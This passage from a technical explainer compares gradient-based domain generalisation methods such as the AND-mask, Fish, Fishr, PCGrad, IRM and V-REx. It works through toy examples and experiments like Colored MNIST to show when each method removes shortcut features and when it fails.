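| All four domains, gradients averaged without a mask | 75.1% |
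| All four domains, AND-mask | 77.3% |
| Continuous mask, κ = 0.1 | 76.5% |
| Continuous mask, κ = 0.5 | 79.4% |
| Continuous mask, κ = 2 | 77.1% |
| Continuous mask, unrelated problems grouped together | 73.6% |

The mask itself added about four points to the unmasked run, about two of which came from its continuous form. Cheng and colleagues describe the ordinary baseline as trained on the same problems with the pooled loss, so it should have performed like the unmasked run, but it scored ten points lower and they do not explain why. Their SAND-mask baseline also scored below the unmasked run, at 71.4%, so the comparison with other methods is hard to trust.

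The last row shows how much the mask's effect depends on the environments, since the masked student did worse than the unmasked one when the grouped problems had different logic. For a variance mask to work, the useful gradients must match in size as well as in sign, which is more likely when the four problems share the same steps. Leakage between training and test data affected accuracy more than any of these choices. When versions of the same original problem could appear in both sets, accuracy rose to 89.2%, above the teacher's 88.7%.

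An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 4.6 hours with the mask and 2.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues mainly compare the masked run with a 2.1-hour run that trained only on the original problems, and they attribute 70% of the extra time to processing four versions of each problem. They did not measure how many epochs either method needs to reach a given accuracy, which would test convergence speed more directly.

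The last step of the printed algorithm also doesn't specify the signs of the two thin factors. Flipping both signs leaves their product unchanged but reverses the updates to $A$ and $B$, so a step could raise the loss instead of lowering it. The actual program must have fixed the signs somehow, but until someone repeats the experiment, the 79.4% is weak evidence for the mask.

### Penalising differences between gradients

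Cheng and colleagues abbreviate their method to IGA, the same initials as an older method by Koyama and Yamaguchi. The older method uses the same variance, but adds it to the loss:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1E\sum_e\big\|\nabla L_e(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta)\big\|^2$$

Unlike a mask, which only filters the updates that the pooled loss produces, a penalty adds updates that move the parameters towards places where the gradients match. Each step with a penalty takes more computation, because the program has to differentiate the gradients.

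The Koyama-Yamaguchi penalty has no effect in the cow model. The two gradients, $w-0.6$ and $w-0.8$, differ by 0.2 at every value of $w$, so the penalty is constant and training still ends at $w=0.7$. The penalty also cannot rule out the patchwork solution to the two chess books, which combines arrows and notes. Both books have zero loss and zero gradient there, so the penalty is zero. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) argue more generally in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* that if plain averaging finds a solution that is optimal in every training environment, the penalty cannot reject it.

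### How Fish rewards the inner product

Shi and colleagues reward the inner product of the environments' gradients instead. For two environments, their objective is

$$L(\theta)-\gamma\,\nabla L_A(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_B(\theta),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reward. With more environments, they average the inner product over all pairs. If it is positive, a small step that lowers the loss in A also lowers it in B. In the model of the chess books, the first gradients for chess knowledge, arrows and notes are $(-1,-3,0)$ and $(-1,0,-3)$. Their inner product is 1, and all of it comes from chess knowledge.

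Optimising this objective directly again requires second derivatives. Fish, the algorithm that Shi and colleagues propose, avoids them:

1. Make a copy of the model.
2. Visit the environments in random order, and update the copy with an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$ on a batch from each.
3. Move the original model a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards the copy, and start again.

The reward comes from taking the steps one after another. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the two gradients at the starting point and $H_A$ and $H_B$ for the Hessians. After a step on A, the copy has moved by $-\alpha g_A$, so the gradient it meets in B is roughly $g_B-\alpha H_Bg_A$. The two steps together move the copy by

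$$-\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\alpha^2H_Bg_A.$$

The opposite order gives $\alpha^2H_Ag_B$ as the last term. Averaged over the two orders, the movement is

$$-\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\big(H_Bg_A+H_Ag_B\big)=-\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B),$$

by the product rule. The first part is plain averaging, and the second part climbs the inner product. (One line of the published proof has the opposite sign, which is a misprint.)

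The formula holds for a model with one parameter. Let $L_A=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $L_B=\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$, and start at $\theta=0$ with $\alpha=0.1$. The gradients are −1 and −2, so their inner product is 2.

- A step on A leads to 0.1, where B's gradient is −1.9, and a step on B then leads to 0.29.
- In the opposite order, the copy goes to 0.2 and then to 0.28.
- The average of the two orders is 0.285. Using both starting gradients would have led to 0.3.

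The inner product is $(\theta-1)(\theta-2)$, whose slope at zero is −3. The formula therefore predicts a correction of $0.005\times(-3)=-0.015$, which is exactly the difference.

The correction holds the parameter back because the inner product depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. Both gradients shrink as the model approaches its minima, so the correction partly rewards staying away from those minima. In this example, the objective has no minimum if $\gamma$ exceeds ½. When Shi and colleagues optimised the inner product directly, they divided it by the lengths of the gradients to keep the gradients from exploding.

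The earlier example with three curvatures shows how this affects speed. The two environments' curvatures are 0.05 and 1, or the reverse, in the first two directions and 0.5 in the third. Near the shared minimum, each rule behaves like gradient descent with these curvatures:

| Rule | Directions 1 and 2, where curvatures differ | Direction 3, where they match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.525 | 0.5 |
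| Geometric mean | 0.224 | 0.5 |
| Koyama-Yamaguchi penalty, λ = 1 | 0.976 | 0.5 |
| Inner-product reward, γ = 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.25 |

The geometric mean, the Koyama-Yamaguchi penalty and the inner-product reward all favour agreement, and none of them moves a shared minimum, but they affect the speed of convergence near it quite differently. The geometric mean slows convergence in the directions where the environments differ. The penalty speeds it up in those directions, because it removes the mismatch by removing the error. The inner-product reward slows convergence most in the direction where the environments match.

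For the chess books, the reward also leaves the final solution unchanged. When the weights start at zero, every step of Fish combines the two books' gradients, which are multiples of $(1,3,0)$ and $(1,0,3)$. The weight on chess therefore always equals a third of the combined weight on arrows and notes. The only zero-loss solution with that property is the patchwork that plain averaging finds. The AND-mask avoids this constraint because it deletes single components of a gradient. A network with hidden layers is less constrained, since its gradients change direction as it learns new features.

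Shi and colleagues first tested Fish on a small linear problem with four yes-or-no inputs. One input predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every environment. Each of the others reaches 97% in its own environment but at most 57% elsewhere. Plain averaging scored 97% in training and 57% in the test environment, while Fish scored 93% in both. But plain averaging also scores 93% in both if it starts from zero weights and takes only one step on the logistic loss. The first input appears in both training environments, so that step gives it nearly twice the weight of the others. Fish's result on this problem could therefore have the same explanation as stopping plain averaging early, and the test can't show whether it does.

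Their second test is more convincing. The network had to tell squares from ovals, and each training environment had its own pair of colours, one for each shape. In the test images, colour and shape were unrelated. All the methods reached 100% accuracy in training. With ten environments, Fish scored above 90% on the test images, while plain averaging was at chance and needed at least 40 environments to reach 95%. When the data was grouped at random instead of by environment, Fish also fell to chance at ten environments. So the gain came from comparing environments, not just from taking several small steps in a row.

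Fish was about ten times faster than optimising the inner product directly, but Ramé and colleagues call it impractical because it takes $E$ times as long to train as plain averaging. Its $E$ steps must run in sequence, whereas plain averaging can compute the environments' gradients in parallel. When there were many environments, Shi and colleagues sampled five or ten for each round, and on most of their larger datasets they started from a model already trained by plain averaging. Fish also doesn't allow $\gamma$ to be set directly, because $\alpha$ determines the strength of the reward. Shi and colleagues found that a version with an adjustable $\gamma$ made little difference.

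### How Fishr compares the spread of gradients

The methods so far compare one average gradient per environment. Fishr, by Ramé and colleagues, looks at how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each environment. If $g_e^i$ is the gradient of example $i$ and $g_e$ is the environment's average, then

$$v_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_i\big(g_e^i-g_e\big)^2,\qquad \text{penalty}=\lambda\,\frac1E\sum_e\|v_e-\bar v\|^2,$$

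where the square in the first formula applies to each component separately and $\bar v$ is the mean of the $v_e$. The penalty is zero when every environment has the same spread in every parameter.

One reason for choosing the spread is its link to curvature. For the logistic loss near a minimum, the variance of the gradients approximates the diagonal of the Hessian, up to scale. On a small trained network, Ramé and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 between the two, where 1 means exactly proportional. They acknowledge that theory does not fully justify the approximation. Where the approximation holds, matching the variances is a way to match the curvatures and lower the inconsistency score with little computation.

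The variances also contain information about the environments' errors, and this is what helps with the cows. Give the model a bias, a constant added to every prediction, alongside its weight on colour. The gradient for the bias is the prediction error itself, so its variance is the mean squared error:

$$v_A=1+w^2-1.2w,\qquad v_B=1+w^2-1.6w$$

They differ by $0.4w$ because colour is a better guide in the second country. The variances for the colour weight differ by a constant, so the penalty is $0.04\lambda w^2$ plus a constant, and training ends at

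$$w=\frac{0.7}{1+0.08\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=100$ this is 0.08. Fishr can remove the shortcut even though the gradients in both countries point towards using it, because colour does not work equally well in both. But the penalty raises the curvature from 1 to 9, so the largest stable step size falls from 2 to about 0.22.

Equal error does not always indicate invariance. If one hospital's labels are noisier than another's, a model that uses only invariant features will have unequal errors, and the penalty will push it away from those features. Fishr also cannot reject the patchwork in the chess books, because every example has a gradient of zero, so both variances are zero.

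Ramé and colleagues tested Fishr on Colored MNIST, where a network classifies digits as below or above 5. Random noise flips a quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label correctly 75% of the time. Its colour matches the label on 80% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but on only 10% in the test. Plain averaging scored 86.4% in training and 14.0% in the test, while Fishr scored 69.6% and 71.2%. They used a schedule that others had tuned for IRM, with a weak penalty for 190 epochs and then a much stronger one. The network could learn quickly at first, and its training accuracy fell only after the penalty increased.

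Fishr adds little time to each step. For large networks, Ramé and colleagues apply it only to the last layer, and they use software that computes all the individual gradients in one pass. Training took 2.7% longer on a dataset with 7 classes and 6.5% longer on one with 345.

### Avoiding harm is a different goal

Another family of methods removes conflicts between gradients before averaging them. PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training one network on several tasks, checks each pair of gradients. If their inner product is negative, it subtracts the conflicting part:

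$$g_A\leftarrow g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\,g_B$$

It does the same for $g_B$, using the original $g_A$, and then averages the results. For example, if $g_A=(4,1)$ and $g_B=(-1,1)$, their inner product is −3 and their plain average is $(1.5,1)$. A step along that average raises the loss in B. PCGrad changes the gradients to $(2.5,2.5)$ and $(-0.29,1.18)$, and a step along their average, $(1.10,1.84)$, lowers both losses.

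With three or more environments, removing one conflict can create another. Jacobian descent (Quinton and Rey) handles all the environments together by stacking their gradients as the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian $J$, and turning that matrix into a single update. A rule such as their UPGrad chooses a direction $u$ for which no entry of $Ju$ is negative, so a small step along $-u$ raises no environment's loss, to first order. With two environments, UPGrad and PCGrad give the same update.

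Removing gradient conflicts need not slow learning, as UPGrad's results on training loss showed, but each step requires more computation. In Cheng and colleagues' language-model experiments, an epoch with a version of PCGrad took 4.2 hours, nearly twice as long as with ordinary fine-tuning.

But a shortcut can help every training environment. In the cow model, both countries' gradients increase the weight on colour until it reaches 0.6, so there is no conflict to remove. Past that point, the gradients have opposite signs and no movement can help one country without harming the other, so PCGrad and UPGrad stop. Starting from zero and taking small steps, the methods end here:

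| Rule | Final weight on colour |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.70 |
| Continuous mask, Koyama-Yamaguchi penalty, Fish | 0.70 |
| AND-mask, SAND-mask, PCGrad, UPGrad | 0.60 |
| Fishr, λ = 100 | 0.08 |

In Colored MNIST, avoiding harm to any training environment can work against invariance. A network that relies on colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, while one that relies on shape is right 75% of the time in both. Switching from colour to shape therefore raises the error in both environments, which PCGrad and UPGrad are designed to avoid.

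## How does invariant risk minimisation enforce invariance?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) enforces invariance by searching for a representation of the data on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. In practice, it adds a penalty to the loss whenever rescaling the model's predictions would lower the error in some environment. Unlike PCGrad and UPGrad, it can trade higher training error in every environment for less reliance on a shortcut.

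### One problem inside another

Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $\omega$ turns the features into a prediction. For the photographs of cows, $\Phi$ might keep the animal's shape and discard the colour of the ground. The IRM problem is then

$$\min_{\Phi,\,\omega}\ \frac1E\sum_{e}L_e(\omega\circ\Phi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \omega\in\arg\min_{\bar\omega}L_e(\bar\omega\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

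Invariant risk minimisation minimises the pooled loss over pairs of representation and classifier, but allows only pairs where no other classifier using the same features would do better in any single environment. The problem has two levels because checking this condition means solving a separate training problem for each environment.

The classifier can use only what the representation $\Phi$ keeps, so it cannot use colour if $\Phi$ discards it. If $\Phi$ keeps only colour, the best classifier makes more confident predictions in the country where colour predicts correctly 90% of the time than in the country where it does so 80% of the time. No single classifier is optimal in both countries, so this representation fails the condition.

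For the squared and logistic losses, an unrestricted classifier is optimal if it predicts the average label for each value of the features. The condition therefore requires that average to be the same in every environment, at least for feature values that occur in all of them. For the logistic loss, Lopez-Paz writes this condition as conditional independence, $Y\perp \text{environment}\mid\Phi(X)$. Once we know a photograph's features, knowing its country gives no further information about its label.

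A representation that discards everything can also meet the condition, for example if cows and camels are equally common in both countries. The objective includes the pooled loss to rule out such a representation.

### From two levels to one penalty

Solving the two-level problem directly takes too much computation for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty. The distance between the classifier $\omega$ and the best classifier for each environment works poorly as a penalty, though it is an obvious candidate.

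In the regression from the first section, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with a noise variance of 1. If the representation is $(X_1,\,cX_2)$ and the classifier uses only the first feature, the squared distance to the best classifier is $\tfrac14(1+1/c^2)$ for $c\neq0$. It is 0.5 at $c=1$ and about 2,500 at $c=0.01$, because the best classifier has to put a large weight on the second feature to make up for its small scale. The distance is zero at $c=0$, where the representation is invariant, but it grows as $c$ approaches zero, so gradient descent would move away from the invariant solution.

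The slope of the loss with respect to the classifier is a better measure because it changes smoothly with the representation and, for a convex loss, is zero exactly when the classifier is optimal. But halving the features and doubling the classifier halves the slope without changing any prediction. This divides the penalty, which is the squared slope, by four. Repeating it would drive the penalty to zero without making the model any more invariant.

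Fixing the classifier closes the loophole. This costs nothing in the linear case, because the representation can absorb any change to the classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number is enough for linear models, and they set it to 1. The representation $\Phi$ now produces the whole prediction, and the training objective, called IRMv1, is

$$L(\Phi)+\lambda\,\frac1E\sum_e\left(\frac{d}{d\omega}\,L_e(\omega\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{\omega=1}\right)^2.$$

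Invariant risk minimisation sums over the environments instead of averaging them, which does not change the solution. Training keeps $\omega$ fixed at 1, and the program only computes how the loss would change if $\omega$ moved slightly.

Parascandolo and colleagues explain the penalty as a test of whether a classifier's predictions in an environment should be more or less confident. Raising $\omega$ above 1 makes them more confident, and lowering it below 1 makes them less confident. If either change would lower an environment's loss, the penalty is positive. The test is weaker than the original condition because it checks only one adjustment, applied to all the predictions together. A model that is too confident on some photographs and not confident enough on others can still pass.

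For a linear model with weights $v$, the slope is $v^\top\nabla L_e(v)$ by the chain rule. The penalty is therefore zero if each environment's gradient is zero or perpendicular to the weights, even if the perpendicular gradients are large.

Squaring a slope estimated from a small batch also squares its noise, so the estimated penalty is too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by computing the slope on two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying the results. Each training step also has to differentiate a gradient, as with the Koyama-Yamaguchi penalty.

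### What a penalty can do that a mask cannot

Because it is a penalty, IRMv1 can move a parameter in a direction that no environment's loss favours.

In the model with a single weight $w$ on the colour of the ground, the two countries' gradients are $w-0.6$ and $w-0.8$, so the slopes with respect to $\omega$ are $w(w-0.6)$ and $w(w-0.8)$. Both slopes are zero only at $w=0$. At $w=0.3$, increasing $w$ would reduce the loss in both countries, so the AND-mask allows the update, and the pooled gradient is −0.4. With $\lambda=100$, the penalty adds a gradient of +3, so the weight falls instead. Training from $w=0$ ends at about $w=0.007$ with the penalty and $w=0.6$ with the AND-mask.

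However, if plain averaging has already taken the weight to 0.7, the same penalty moves it only to about 0.685. The slopes there are small because the weight lies between the two countries' best values, and moving the weight much further would raise the penalty before lowering it. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that their objective is non-convex and therefore sensitive to where training starts.

### A cause, a target and an effect

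The regression shows how the penalty favours a cause of $Y$ over an effect. Let $\sigma^2$, the variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$, now be 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The best coefficient on the cause, $X_1$, used alone is still 1 in both environments, while that on the effect, $X_2$, used alone is 0.67 in the first and 0.89 in the second.

For the rule $\hat Y=aX_1$, the slope of the mean squared error with respect to $\omega$ is $2\sigma^2a(a-1)$. It is zero at $a=1$ whatever the noise variance. For $\hat Y=bX_2$, the slopes are $2b(3b-2)$ and $2b(9b-8)$, and the only value that makes both zero is $b=0$. A negative slope in this table means that larger predictions would lower the error, and a positive slope means that smaller ones would:

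| Rule | Slope at σ² = 1 | Slope at σ² = 4 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| $0.67X_2$ | 0 | −2.67 | 1.00 |
| $0.89X_2$ | 1.19 | 0 | 0.85 |
| $0.29X_1+0.71X_2$ (plain averaging) | 0.61 | −0.61 | 0.71 |

The invariant rule has the highest error of the four, so the pooled loss alone would never select it.

No mixture of the two inputs escapes the penalty either. For $\hat Y=aX_1+bX_2$, the slope is

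$$2\big(\sigma^2q+b^2\big),\qquad q=(a+b)^2+b^2-a-2b.$$

This can be zero at both $\sigma^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$ only if $q$ and $b$ are both zero, which leaves $a=0$ or $a=1$. With $a=0$ the model always predicts zero and has an average error of 5, twice that of the invariant rule, so minimising the loss selects $a=1$, which predicts from $X_1$.

Relying on gradient agreement would give the wrong answer here. At the rule $\hat Y=X_1$, the gradients for $(a,b)$ are $(0,-2)$ in one environment and $(0,-8)$ in the other. Gradient descent would increase $b$ in both environments, so the AND-mask would let the model start using $X_2$. The IRMv1 penalty is zero at this rule because both gradients are perpendicular to the weights $(1,0)$.

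Putting some weight on $X_2$ still lowers the loss, and the penalty is weak when that weight is small. At $\lambda=1{,}000$ the best solution has a weight of about 0.1 on $X_2$, and at $\lambda=1{,}000{,}000$ the weight is about 0.01. A large $\lambda$ also slows training. At the invariant rule, $\lambda=1{,}000$ raises the curvature for the coefficient on $X_1$ from 5 to about 68,000, so plain gradient descent needs steps thousands of times smaller to stay stable. The short program that Arjovsky and colleagues print for a similar example weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the loss and runs for 50,000 steps.

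Two environments are enough in this example, but the general guarantee needs more. For linear models with $d$ inputs and a representation that keeps $r$ independent features, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training carries over to all environments if there are more than

$$d-r+\frac dr$$

sufficiently varied training environments. With 20 inputs, that means more than 12 environments if the representation keeps ten features and more than 39 if it keeps only one. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, and later theorems describe cases where IRM fails.

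They also tested larger versions of the regression, with ten causes, ten effects and three training environments. In some versions they mixed the inputs together or added a hidden common cause. IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than plain averaging in every version, usually by orders of magnitude.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images using Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits later used to test Fishr. Colour agrees with the label on 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Because a quarter of the labels are flipped, a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time, while one that uses only colour is right on 85% of the pooled training images.

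| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain averaging on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRM's training accuracy was 16.6 points lower than plain averaging's, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher. Some of the drop in training accuracy was unavoidable, since no invariant predictor can exceed 75%. Plain averaging's training accuracy was slightly higher than colour and shape together allow on new images, presumably because the network memorised some of the exceptions.

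IRM also did worse than the network that never saw colour, by 2.7 points in training and 6.1 in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues found its predictions were closer to invariant than those of plain averaging, but not fully invariant, especially where the model was most confident. They suspect too few images had such confident predictions to measure small differences between the environments.

The experiment shows that IRM can remove a shortcut from a neural network, but the experiment's designers knew what the shortcut was and varied its strength across the training environments. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's four inventors, now concedes that the evidence for preferring IRM to plain averaging was limited.

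### Two ideas of invariance

IRM rejects grass as a sign of a cow because its accuracy differs between the two countries, at 80% in one and 90% in the other. Parascandolo and colleagues, who treat each photograph as an environment, use the AND-mask to reject grass because some photographs of cows have none.

Invariant risk minimisation allows a feature to be wrong often, provided that it is wrong equally often in every environment. This is less strict than requiring the feature to be right on nearly every example.

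When labels are noisy, as in Colored MNIST, a strict agreement threshold can block the invariant feature, shape. If each image is its own environment, the agreement score $|2p-1|$ is 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour. A threshold below 0.5 keeps both features, one between 0.5 and 0.7 keeps only colour, and one above 0.7 blocks both, so no threshold keeps only shape. IRM can prefer shape because shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in both training environments.

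But IRM also depends on the noise. If 25% of the labels were wrong in one environment and 15% in the other, shape would predict the label correctly 75% and 85% of the time, and IRM would treat it as a shortcut too. This is because flipping labels changes the average label for a given shape. The regression doesn't have this problem, although its noise also varies, because noise with a mean of zero leaves the average of $Y$ for a given $X_1$ unchanged.

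The AND-mask does better than IRM on the two chess books. A model that combines red arrows and handwritten notes makes no errors in either book, so every slope is zero, and so is the IRM penalty. The AND-mask can block both shortcuts from the start because each appears in only one book. It suits shortcuts that are confined to single environments, whereas IRM is for those that every environment shares at different strengths.

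### Comparing losses instead of slopes

Reweighting the environments in the pooled loss does not make a model invariant. Robust training, one form of reweighting, minimises the highest loss in any environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. In the regression, minimising any such average still gives $X_2$ a large weight.

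Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises differences between the losses. Its most common form, V-REx, minimises

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1E\sum_e\big(L_e(\theta)-L(\theta)\big)^2.$$

This needs no second derivatives. In the cow model, the two countries' losses differ by $0.2w$, and training ends at

$$w=\frac{0.7}{1+0.02\lambda}.$$

That is 0.23 with $\lambda=100$, and it approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows. Starting from 0.7 makes no difference, because this objective has only one minimum.

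Like Fishr, V-REx can fail when one environment is noisier than another, as in the regression. The invariant rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has an error of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, so V-REx penalises it. The only linear rule with equal errors is $\hat Y=X_2$, whose error is 1 in both, so a large $\lambda$ drives the model towards that shortcut.

### IRM as a game

In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) keep the original two-level problem but solve it by training a separate classifier for each environment. The model's prediction is the average of all the classifiers. Training adjusts each environment's classifier in turn to lower that environment's loss, leaving the others fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, no such adjustment lowers that environment's loss.

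In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, each environment has its own classifier, and predictions use the average of these classifiers. The paper proves that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Changing one environment's classifier can then turn the average into any allowed classifier. At equilibrium, no such change lowers that environment's loss, so the average is already optimal in every environment. The proof also covers nonlinear classifiers, but it does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

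In the cow model, the weights never settle if the representation includes colour. Let the weight on colour be the average of $w_A$ and $w_B$. Adjusting $w_A$ brings the average to 0.6, the best value for the first country, and adjusting $w_B$ then brings it to 0.8, the best value for the second. The average keeps alternating between these values, while $w_A$ falls by 0.4 and $w_B$ rises by 0.4 in each round.

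Ahuja and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a set of coloured clothing images. Training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the model relied heavily on colour, and about 75%, when it hardly used it. They stopped training when the accuracy fell below a threshold they had chosen by looking at the accuracy curve.

On Colored MNIST, the game with a fixed representation reached 59.9% test accuracy, compared with 62.8% for the paper's own run of IRM. Its results varied much less over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points compared with 9.6 for IRM. On the clothing images, a version that also trained the representation reached 70.2%, while IRM reached 55.3%. These results depend on stopping training in the less accurate state, which makes sense only if one already knows that the extra accuracy comes from a shortcut.

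## When does invariant risk minimisation fail, and is optimisation to blame?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can fail because its objective is lowest for a model that uses a shortcut, or because training doesn't reach the right model even though that model has the lowest objective. Better optimisation can repair only the second failure.

### A shortcut that passes the test

IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, tests only whether scaling all of a model's predictions up or down would lower the loss in some environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that a model can pass this test while using a shortcut, even with unlimited data. In a cows-and-camels version of their example, the animal's shape matches the label on 90% of photographs in both countries, while the colour of the ground matches it on 80% in one country and 75%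 in the other. For a given label, whether the shape matches is independent of whether the colour does.

Code the features and the label as ±1, and let the model predict $u$ times shape plus $w$ times colour, with half the squared error as the loss. Write $c_e$ for the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 in the first country and 0.5 in the second. The slope that IRMv1 penalises is then

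$$u^2+w^2-0.8u+c_e\,w\,(1.6u-1).$$

Only $c_e$ differs between the countries, so both slopes can be zero only if $w(1.6u-1)=0$. One possibility is $w=0$, which gives $u=0$ or $u=0.8$. The other is $u=0.625$, which gives $w=\pm0.33$.

| Model | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss in the two countries | Loss where colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.30 |
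| Shape only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last two models both have a penalty of zero, but the one that uses colour has the lower training loss, so IRMv1 selects it. It relies on colour more than plain averaging does, and raising λ makes the problem worse. (Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for plain averaging in the last column, but their own predictor gives 0.30.)

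Adding more environments of the same kind does not help, because at $u=0.625$ the term containing $c_e$ vanishes and the slope is zero in every country, however reliable colour is there. IRMv1 would select the shape-only model if the training set included different environments, such that colour was right on between 29% and 71% of the training photographs on average.

By the same algebra, if shape has a correlation of $s$ with the label, the extra solutions have $w^2=\tfrac12-1/(4s^2)$, so they exist only if shape predicts the label correctly for more than about 85% of the photographs. In Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task from the previous section, shape is correct only 75% of the time, which is why IRMv1 could succeed there.

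Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with the rates from their example. IRMv1 did about as badly as plain averaging on the reversed colours, although the theory predicts that a perfectly trained IRMv1 model would do worse. The failure became clearer when the network processed the digit and its colour separately.

This failure comes from testing only one number. The original two-level problem with an unrestricted classifier rules out the model that uses colour, and so does V-REx, which penalises differences between the environments' losses. The two losses are equal only if $w=0$ or $u=1.25$, and $u=1.25$ gives a loss of at least 0.28, so V-REx selects the shape-only model.

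### More shortcuts than environments

The original problem can also have the wrong solution if there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a setting with $d_e$ shortcut features and unlimited data from $E$ environments. Given the label $y=\pm1$, the shortcut and invariant features are normally distributed. The shortcuts in environment $e$ have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, while the invariant features have the same mean and variance in every environment. The classifier receives a reversible mixture of all these features.

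For linear mixtures and linear representations, they prove a sharp threshold:

- If $E>d_e$, every useful representation that satisfies the IRM condition ignores the shortcuts, apart from degenerate cases.
- If $E\le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation uses shortcuts, satisfies the condition and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

The proof of the second part combines several unreliable shortcuts into one that looks reliable. Suppose the shortcuts are the colour of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with variance 1. For cows, their means are (2, 1) in the first country and (1, 3) in the second, and for camels the means have the opposite signs. Neither shortcut is invariant, but twice the colour plus the brightness has a mean of 5 for cows in both countries. The best classifier for this combination is the same in both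 countries, so the combination satisfies the IRM condition.

A classifier that used only this combination would misclassify about 1.3% of the photographs, while one that used a shape feature with mean 1 and variance 1 would misclassify 16%. Minimising the pooled loss therefore selects a model that uses the combination. A third country with means of (1, 1) would show that the combination is not invariant, because its mean there is 3 instead of 5.

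In general, the combination must satisfy one equation per environment and has one adjustable weight per shortcut, which explains the threshold. With ten invariant features and ten shortcuts, IRM needs 11 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier guarantee required more than 12 and didn't show what happens with fewer. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to contain far more shortcuts than there are environments.

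For nonlinear models, they construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and all the features elsewhere. With 1,000 shortcut dimensions, their bound implies that this predictor differs from a purely invariant one on fewer than one training example in ten trillion, so the IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. But in a sufficiently distant environment, it behaves like plain averaging on nearly every example. This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the model memorise where the training data lie.

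### Conditions for success

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result without assuming linear models or normal distributions. They divide the inputs into $X_1$ and $X_2$. The distribution of the label given $X_1$ is the same in every environment, and everything else may change in any way. An exact solution of the two-level problem then has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all environments, provided that:

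- every representation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments;
- the training environments together cover all values of $X_1$;
- the representation has more dimensions than $X_1$;
- in regression, the label's probability density is continuous, and in classification, at least two labels are possible for every value of $X_1$.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, and the combination of colour and brightness violates it. Toyota and Fukumizu write that sufficient conditions for it are still unknown in their general setting. The last condition excludes classification tasks in which the invariant features determine the label completely. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes a remedy for such tasks by Ahuja and colleagues, who added a limit on the information that the representation may keep. (*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) is a software library for testing models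 on data from changing sources.)

A task can also have several invariant predictors. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a fixed relation to the label in every environment, but the second feature is uninformative more often in some environments than in others. If the second feature is informative in the training environments, IRM selects it, even though the first performs better in the worst case. Similarly, a symptom might always mean the same thing but be rare at another hospital.

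### Unequal noise

Like the unequal label noise in the previous section, unequal noise in the inputs can mislead IRM and V-REx. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, add random noise to both inputs in the example with 90% shape accuracy. The noise has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in one environment, and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the other.

For a model that uses only shape, the noise raises the average squared input from 1 to 1.05 in the first environment and 1.03 in the second. The best weights on shape are then $0.8/1.05=0.76$ and $0.8/1.03=0.78$. Even this small difference means that no single non-zero weight makes both slopes zero. As λ grows without limit, both IRMv1 and V-REx produce a model that always predicts zero, with a loss of 0.50.

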